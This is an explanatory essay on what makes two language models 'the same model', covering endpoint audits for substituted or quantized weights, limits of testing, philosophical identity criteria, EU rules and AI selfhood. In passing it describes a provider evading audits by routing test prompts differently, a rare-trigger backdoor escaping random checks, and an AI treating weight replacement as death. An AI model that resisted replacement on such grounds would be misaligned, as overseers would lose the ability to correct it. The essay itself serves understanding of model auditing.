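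In the third step, the auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor generates replies locally under 16 to 19 configurations, which include various temperatures, a default system prompt, penalties for repeating words, and weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. With 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 replies.

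Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 endpoints that they classified as honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They used short replies of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and long replies of up to 400 tokens with each provider's own settings. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate for any honest endpoint, and the power when a closely related model (the previous release for Qwen, a sibling model for Gemma) wrote 10% of the replies.

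| Model and replies | Highest false-alarm rate | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

An endpoint counts as "honest" here if it advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights or didn't state its precision, documented no system prompt of its own, and obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody checked the weights, so the false-alarm rates depend partly on what the providers reported.

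Across all six substitute models, the power with 200 requests was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release. In the worst one, with long replies from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced. The power under those conditions was 100% when another company served the same substitute, so how a provider runs a substitute can matter as much as which model it is.

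The large set of honest configurations also makes detection harder. Mei and colleagues calibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test on the same set, and it never detected the main substitutes at 10%. The adapted version was at a disadvantage because it used two replies per prompt instead of ten, but a separate check on Qwen with ten replies did no better.

### Is a rounded copy honest?

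IRIS, a method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), would better help an auditor catch providers that round the weights. It repeatedly asks an endpoint for short random strings, such as 16 random bits. The strings that language models produce differ from truly random ones in characteristic ways, so a classifier can learn to recognize the models from features such as symbol frequencies and run lengths.

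Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers that offered the same three open models. They scored each pair of providers by AUROC, which is 0.5 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it separates the two perfectly. They could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. A 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model scored 0.97 against an 8-bit version, while two providers that ran a Llama model in different 16-bit formats scored 0.53, close to guessing.

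API-TAIL, by contrast, flagged 4-bit endpoints in at most 1.3% of audits on short replies. On long replies, it never flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints and flagged the five Gemma ones in 2% to 53% of audits, though most of those five also ignored the temperature setting. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different models and tested for different relations. IRIS's comparison of providers tests whether two endpoints behave identically, while API-TAIL tests whether an endpoint behaves like any member of a set that deliberately includes rounded weights.

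The 0.97 may not be due to rounding alone. Two providers that both advertised 8-bit versions of a Mistral model scored 1.00 against each other, a perfect separation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the low-level software, but a hidden prompt or a different setting could also cause it. IRIS detects that something differs but doesn't identify the cause.

Choosing which configurations count as honest therefore partly decides what counts as the same model before testing begins. A provider that serves weights rounded to 4 bits can fail the audit unless the set includes them, in which case they count as the advertised model. The choice of settings matters too. Qwen's own endpoint appears to penalize repeated words. API-TAIL flagged it in 3.5% of audits of short replies when the set included such penalties, and in 26.9% when Mei and colleagues removed them. Another provider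 documented that it adds its own system prompt. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although the provider may well have been running exactly the right weights.

Collecting more data can't correct a badly chosen set of acceptable configurations. If an auditor included the previous release of Qwen in the set, a provider that replaced the new model with the old one would count as honest. The choice needn't be arbitrary, since a contract or the developer's documentation can specify which settings and how much rounding are acceptable. But a report that an endpoint "passed" means little unless it lists the configurations in the set.

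### What a finite number of tests can establish

Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit, ReLU(x1 − 100), to the small network and gives it an outgoing weight of 1. The new network agrees with the original whenever x1 is at most 100, so even a million test inputs in that range would show no difference, but the two networks differ at (101, 0). The same construction works against any finite list of test inputs, because one can always add a unit that outputs zero on all of them. A finite number of tests can therefore show that two networks compute different functions, but can't prove that they compute the same one.

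This argument assumes that the tester knows little about the networks. Someone who knows that a function is a polynomial of limited degree can identify it from finitely many exact values, just as two points determine a straight line. A language model also has finitely many possible inputs of a given length, but there are too many to test. Llama 3, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, has about 10^255 possible prompts of 50 tokens.

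Tests that find a difference also have limits. Two endpoints may return different text because they run on different hardware, which shows that their functions differ as executed but not that they would differ in exact arithmetic. A test that compares random samples will also occasionally flag two copies of the same model as different by chance.

Users arguably seldom need two models to match on every input. They need to know that the models differ little on the inputs they care about, and random sampling can show that. Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompts at random from a company's customer requests, runs both models with greedy decoding, and gets the same answer every time. If the models differed on 1% or more of such requests, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that they differ on less than 1%. The calculation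 doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts.

Passing an ordinary audit is much weaker evidence. With short replies from Qwen and 200 requests, API-TAIL had a power of only 9% when 5% of the replies came from the previous release, so a provider making this substitution would pass about nine times out of ten. To certify that a difference is small, the auditor has to start by assuming that it exceeds the limit and collect enough data to reject that assumption.

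Even then, the certificate covers only the stated range of inputs. A backdoor that responds to one request in a million would stay well within a 1% limit, and random sampling would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of finding it. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary requests, randomly sampling them won't find it at all.

The guarantee also fails if a provider treats test prompts differently from others. A request for 16 random bits is easy to recognize, and a dishonest provider could send it to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the test inside an ordinary request, for instance by asking for a few random digits before the answer. They concede that a provider could still evade the test if it understands what each request is for.

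## Competing answers: bits, function, internal organization, origin or purpose

An auditor who decides which configurations of a model are acceptable has already partly decided what "the same model" means. That decision can be based on the weights' numerical values, the function they compute, the model's internal organization, its origin, or the reason for asking. These criteria often lead to the same answer, so a case where their answers differ is useful.

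Suppose an archive holds the released weights of a language model and four other items:

- a copy with its hidden units in another order;
- a copy rounded to 4 bits;
- a giant lookup table that lists the original's exact output for every possible input;
- the same numbers as the original, which another company got by training with the same code, data and random starting point.

The table below shows which items count as the same model as the original, and how many models the archive holds.

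| Sameness of | Reordered | 4-bit | Lookup table | Independent run | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | No | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| Function | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Organization | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | 2 or 3 |
| Origin | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |

### Identical numbers

On the strictest of these accounts, two copies are the same model if and only if they have the same architecture and the same weight at every position. The best argument for this account is that copies that meet this condition define the same function and respond in the same way to further training, rounding and pruning. Anyone who has both files can also check the condition, which isn't true of the conditions in the other accounts.

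If two models are the same only when their bits match, a reordered copy counts as a new model. Even a small language model has an astronomical number of orderings, so it would count as that many different models, all giving the same answers. The same problem arises with source code. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, calls it overly strict to require identical code, because adding a comment would then create a new program.

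A defender can reply that even notational differences sometimes matter. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, discuss programs that differ only in their variable names. These seem obviously equivalent, but some compilers would crash if each name were as long as *War and Peace*. Similarly, the order of hidden units matters when averaging two models. The defender can therefore call reordered copies different models that are interchangeable for most purposes. This is consistent, but we still have to decide which differences leave models interchangeable.

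A 4-bit copy is also a new model on this account, though its character may resemble the original's, as one sibling's can resemble another's.

### The same function, from a network or from a table

Most people who use a model see only its outputs. If two networks give the same output for every input, a user has no reason to prefer one, apart from speed and cost. Defining sameness by function also counts networks as the same model when they differ only by reordering, rescaling or changes of basis that preserve the outputs, without listing each one.

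In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues against the similar idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagines that programmers write down a sensible reply for every possible turn of an hour-long conversation. The machine looks up what the two sides have typed so far and prints the stored reply. It would converse as well as a person, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

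A similar table can replace the small network from the first section if its inputs are always 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 |

The network and the table compute the same function on these inputs, so they are the same model if function is all that matters. But they produce their answers differently. Changing the network's last weight from 5 to 6 changes three answers, to 14, 18 and 28, while changing one row of the table changes only one answer.

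Requiring the same architecture doesn't exclude lookup tables. For whole numbers x and k, the expression

ReLU(x − k + 1) − 2ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(x − k − 1)

is 1 if x = k and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network with three hidden units for each entry can therefore store any table of this kind in its weights.

Such a table only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build one for a language model, because an identity condition has to give the right answer in every possible case. Block defends his machine in the same way. He considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible because he is challenging a claim about what intelligence *is*.

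Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" to include how a system works inside. Block answers with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The games look brilliant, but people stop being impressed when they learn the method. So they were already treating good play as evidence of something else, which can be missing even when the play is good.

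The computer scientist Drew McDermott defends the table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, starts from a program that models a person's mind. It reads a remark, updates its beliefs, answers and repeats. Because the conversation lasts at most an hour, software can rewrite the program in steps:

1. Write out the repetitions one after another.
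2. Replace each instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every possible remark.
3. Work out the reply for every branch in advance.

The result is equivalent to a lookup table. Each step preserves the program's behavior, and ordinary compilers make similar changes to speed programs up. McDermott sees no plausible point at which intelligence would disappear and concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had.

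This resembles the sorites argument about pruning and is open to similar objections. Another objection is that the thinking happens in the third step, when the software has to work out a reply for every possible conversation, and that the table only repeats the results. Even if McDermott is right, the table and the program could both be intelligent without being the same program, just as two different people can both be intelligent.

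Someone who identifies models by function can accept that the table and the network are one model with two implementations. This is less strange than it sounds if "model" means roughly "mathematical function". It is much stranger if a model is supposed to have a character, because the table then counts as the same model as the network, while the 4-bit copy, which computes nearly the same function in nearly the same way, does not. Allowing small differences in function would make the 4-bit copy count as the same model, but sameness would no longer be transitive.

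### The same internal organization

Block's example suggests that it matters how a model gets from input to output. On this view, two systems count as the same model if their parts can be paired so that corresponding parts affect each other in the same way. The swapped version of the small network counts as the same model as the original because each hidden unit has a counterpart that does the same job. The lookup table does not, because nothing in it corresponds to the hidden units.

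This account suits people who study how models work, since they want a discovery about one copy to hold for the others. It also suits a developer worried about a hidden tendency, because if two copies share the mechanism behind it, both have the tendency, even if no test has triggered it yet.

Rescaling is harder to classify. Doubling the incoming weights of h1 and halving its outgoing weight raises its output for (1, 1) from 1 to 2, but it still contributes 4 to y. The network's organization has changed if we describe units by how active they are, but not if we describe them by what they contribute. A change of basis in an attention head can change even what every coordinate contributes, preserving only what the head does as a whole.

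Computer scientists disagree about algorithms for the same reason. An algorithm is supposed to be what equivalent programs have in common, but Blass and colleagues argue that no single equivalence relation captures this. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after division, so (30, 12) becomes (12, 6). As 6 divides 12, the answer is 6. Euclid's own version uses subtraction:

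(30, 12) → (18, 12) → (6, 12) → (6, 6).

Most mathematicians call both the division and subtraction versions "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who can't divide could still carry it out. On a very simple computer that divides by repeated subtraction, the difference between the two versions can disappear. For the small network with a duplicated hidden unit, it is similarly debatable whether two units that share one unit's work are a different organization or the same one in more detail.

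Blass and colleagues also describe a way to sort exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by eye and merging the stacks in pairs. With one paper per stack, this is mergesort. With all the papers in one stack, it is insertion sort. Mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms, but no small change in the stack size seems to turn one into the other.

Doubrovinski responds to such difficulties by measuring a distance between programs that compute the same function. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must preserve the function of *every* program, not only the one being rewritten. The distance is the complexity of the most complicated rule in the simplest chain. Adding a comment needs only a very simple rule, and by analogy so does swapping two hidden units.

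Only the most complicated rule counts, so a long chain of simple steps doesn't add up to a large distance. If a is within distance k of b, and b is within k of c, then a is within k of c. A small correction makes the distance the same in both directions, and "within distance k" is then an equivalence relation, unlike the tolerances discussed earlier.

Doubrovinski proves that in general no algorithm can even estimate this distance. The distance also wouldn't help someone who agrees with Block, because it places a program close to its own lookup table. A fairly simple rule can turn any program with a limited set of inputs and a limited running time into such a table by running it on every input.

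### How much of the organization follows from the function

A model's function partly constrains its internal organization. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that two language models with the same outputs must have closely related internal states just before the last step, even if everything earlier differs.

In that last step, a model multiplies its final hidden vector h by a matrix Λ to get a score for each possible next token. Suppose a second model, with vector h* and matrix Λ*, gives the same scores for every input:

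Λ*h* = Λh.

Lee and Kondor assume that both vectors have the same length d, that both matrices have rank d, so that no information in the vectors goes to waste, and that the first model's vectors don't all lie in a smaller space. Some matrix L then undoes Λ*, and multiplying both sides by it gives

h* = LΛh.

The matrix LΛ is invertible and the same for every input, so the two models' final vectors differ only by a change of basis. If the last step adds a bias, the vectors can also differ by a fixed shift. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply nearly matching vectors. How closely the vectors match depends on the matrices in the last step.

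This helps people who want to transfer a tool for reading one model's internal states to another model. But Block's example still counts against the functional account. A lookup table could satisfy the theorem by storing the final vector for every prompt and multiplying it by Λ, without any of the computation that normally produces the vector.

### Making the account precise

The organizational account needs a fixed level of description. One can list the transformations that preserve a network's organization and count two networks as the same model if those transformations can turn one into the other, but someone still has to choose the list. Reordering clearly belongs on it. Rescaling belongs on it for someone studying what each unit contributes, but perhaps not for someone planning to train the model further, since rescaled networks can train differently.

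Rounding weights to 4 bits generally changes the network's function, which puts the copy outside the original's orbit. In the block of four weights we rounded by hand, the smallest became zero, which removed a connection. Still, most units in a good 4-bit copy have an obvious counterpart in the original with nearly the same weights. A coarser description that ignores the exact strength of connections could treat the two networks as the same.

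Appealing to internal organization seems the most natural way to defend the idea that a quantized copy keeps the original's character. A character is a pattern behind many answers, so it can survive changes to a few of them. But nobody has completely described the internal organization of a large language model. Until someone does, "the same organization apart from small differences" is another tolerance, with the usual problem of deciding how large a difference to allow.

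### The same origin

We can also judge whether two sets of weights are the same model by where they came from rather than by what they are like. In a simple version, they are the same model if they come from the same pretraining run. Reordered, quantized and fine-tuned versions then count as the same model as the original, which fits the way people usually talk. This test also fits disputes about copying, where the question is whether one company took another's weights.

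The account treats the original and the independently trained copy in the archive as different models, although their weights are identical. Such a match is possible, because a company could repeat another company's training run exactly if it had the same code, data, random numbers and chips, and software that always gave the same results.

A defender can reply that history matters even when it leaves no trace. A company that trained its own model is in a different legal and moral position from one that stole the file, and each company is responsible for the data it chose to use. This reply is convincing for questions about responsibility, but much less so for questions about what the two models are like, because their separate histories make no difference to that.

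In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) describe an AI agent's self as an organized set of memories, beliefs and goals. On their account, a self's identity depends on how similar its present contents and their roles are, not on how it acquired them. Even memories of invented events belong to an agent's self if the agent treats them as its own past. A similar view of models would group the independent copy with the original. But similarity comes in degrees and isn't transitive, so it can't provide an ordinary identity condition, and Yoshizawa and Kanai don't claim that it settles numerical identity.

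A shared origin is also weak evidence that two models behave alike. The 2-bit file that responded to a simple request with "program program program" was made from a working version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. If a shared origin is enough to make two models the same, that file is the same model as the original, even though it retains hardly any of the original's behavior.

### Europe's rule for new models

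An origin account also has to specify when further training makes a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider's own later changes never create a new model under the guidelines, but an outside company's changes can if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

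Orrick adds that passing the threshold is only "an indicative criterion" for treating the company as a provider, and that the company's obligations are limited to its modification.

Under this rule, an outside company that rounds a model's weights will rarely count as the provider of a new model, because methods such as GPTQ need only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since fine-tuning can noticeably change a model's behavior with far less than a third of the original compute.

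Small modifications can also accumulate. Suppose the original training used 90 units of compute, and five companies in turn each add 20. Each addition is below the threshold of 30, but together they come to 100, more than the original training used. If regulators looked at each step separately, the result would still count as the original model.

The rule makes more sense as a way to assign duties than as a theory of what models are. Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines supports this reading. The draft allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model, and the final version does not. The Commission presumably made this change because it had reconsidered who should have which duties, not because it had learned something new about models.

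### Identity as a convention

If regulators can choose the rule, perhaps there is nothing more to model identity than such choices. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that it is a convention and not a property of the trained system. Engineers name models, give them version numbers and decide whether a change is an update or a replacement, and European law requires the "identification and traceability" of some AI systems. Glukhov argues that all of this presupposes a standard of sameness that people rarely state, and that none of the obvious candidates supplies one:

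- *Function*: a finite number of tests can't establish that two systems agree on every input.
- *Structure*: many different sets of weights compute the same function.
- *Training process*: someone still has to decide when two runs produce the same system.

Glukhov therefore wants anyone who makes a claim about "the same model" to state the standard. Those who rely on behavior should specify the inputs and the tolerance, those who rely on structure should specify which differences don't count, and those who rely on the training process should specify which deviations matter. A quantized model can then count as the same as the original by a behavioral standard but not by a structural one.

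The recommendation is sensible, but the first two arguments don't establish that identity is a convention. Because testing is limited, we can't always find out whether two models have the same function, but there may still be a fact about it. The existence of many equivalent sets of weights is a problem only if a model has to be one of them, and it could instead be the whole orbit of equivalent sets.

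*When are two algorithms the same?* gives a better argument, which is that people have different purposes. Two programs that differ in memory use can be different algorithms to someone who programs phones but not to someone who programs large computers. A mathematician who uses an algorithm in a proof cares mostly about the idea behind it. Similarly, a customer may care about a model's answers, an archivist about resuming its training and a court about who copied whom. None of them is making a mistake, and it is hard to see what would make one of their standards correct for everybody.

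People's interests can also bias which answer they choose. Blass and colleagues point out that the inventor of an algorithm is more likely than a rival who modified it to say the two versions are the same algorithm. A reseller who serves rounded weights has a similar incentive to call them the advertised model. This is a good reason to agree on a standard before a dispute begins.

A convention can still be wrong for its purpose. An archive that wanted to resume training would be mistaken to treat badly rescaled weights as a perfect substitute for the originals, even if everyone had agreed to that standard. Someone who wants to know whether a 4-bit copy keeps the original's character has to specify which traits matter, such as refusals or style, and then test whether the copy has them.

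### Relative identity

The British philosopher Peter Geach held the more radical view that "x is the same as y" is incomplete until someone adds a noun, and that x can be the same F as y without being the same G. The original and its 4-bit copy could then be the same release but different lists of numbers.

Leibniz's law rules out that the original and the copy are one thing but different lists of numbers, so Geach has to give up the law in its usual form. Frege's two-level pattern gets the same benefit without giving up the law. It treats the two files as different things throughout, which have the same lineage but contain different numbers, just as two people can have the same employer and different landlords.

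We can therefore let the standard vary with the purpose without introducing a new kind of identity. "Model" can mean any of several things that a file can have, and the context usually makes clear which one people mean.

### When a convention is not enough

Moral questions are a more serious challenge. Suppose that deleting a model could harm it, and that a company deletes the original weights but keeps the 4-bit copy. Adopting a convention that the copy is the same model wouldn't make the deletion harmless. Whether someone has survived isn't up to regulators in the way that filing requirements are, since regulators create those requirements.

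A defender of conventions can reply, in the spirit of Parfit, that the moral question depends on what remains after the deletion, such as memories, goals and dispositions, and that a convention about the word "same" doesn't change any of these. This reply seems right about survival, but it doesn't remove the need to count. If copies have interests, it matters whether two running side by side have twice the moral weight of one.

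According to Yoshizawa and Kanai, two systems with the same contents realize one functional self, but each system is a separate candidate for having a good or bad life. Because they distinguish interests by content, they say the two systems have the same interests. So even a complete account of when selves are the same wouldn't tell us how many lives could go well or badly.

Their account also suggests that whether an agent's self survives may depend on more than its weights. An agent can keep its personal memories in an external store, which stays the same when someone replaces the model with a 4-bit copy, but the replacement can change how the agent uses those memories.

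### Perhaps the weights are the wrong thing to count

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about the "someone" people seem to be talking to in a chat. He argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware.

According to Congdon's summary, Chalmers's paper concludes that a user's conversation partner is a *thread*, a series of steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before it. Chalmers reaches this conclusion by ruling out three alternatives. Weights are numbers and can't reply to anyone until a machine runs them. The machine isn't the partner either, because providers move chats between machines and run many chats on each. Chalmers also rejects a virtual copy of the model spread over several machines, since a provider can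 switch models mid-conversation without seeming to end the conversation partner.

On this view, a user still has the same conversation partner after the provider switches the chat from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, whether or not that counts as changing the model. Two people who use identical weights are talking to different partners. Congdon objects that the thread is less unified than it seems, because a provider could use a different model for every token and probably still get coherent text. This is an objection to treating a thread as one thing, but it doesn't show that the weights are a better candidate for the conversation partner.

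*The Artificial Self* is more permissive. It lists several boundaries that an AI could coherently draw around itself:

- the weights;
- a character or persona;
- a single conversation;
- a model together with its tools and memory;
- a series of related models;
- all the copies that are running at once.

An AI that identifies with one conversation has little room to learn and grow, and one that identifies with the weights can't be aware of everything it is doing at once. What an AI identifies with also affects what counts as a threat to it. Replacing the weights looks like death to an AI that identifies with them, but more like growing older to one that identifies with a series of models.

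*The Artificial Self* describes experiments in which telling an AI to adopt a different one of these identities could change its behavior as much as giving it different goals. A developer who tells a model that its 4-bit replacement will be "the same model" is therefore choosing a convention, but may also be affecting how the model reacts to the replacement.
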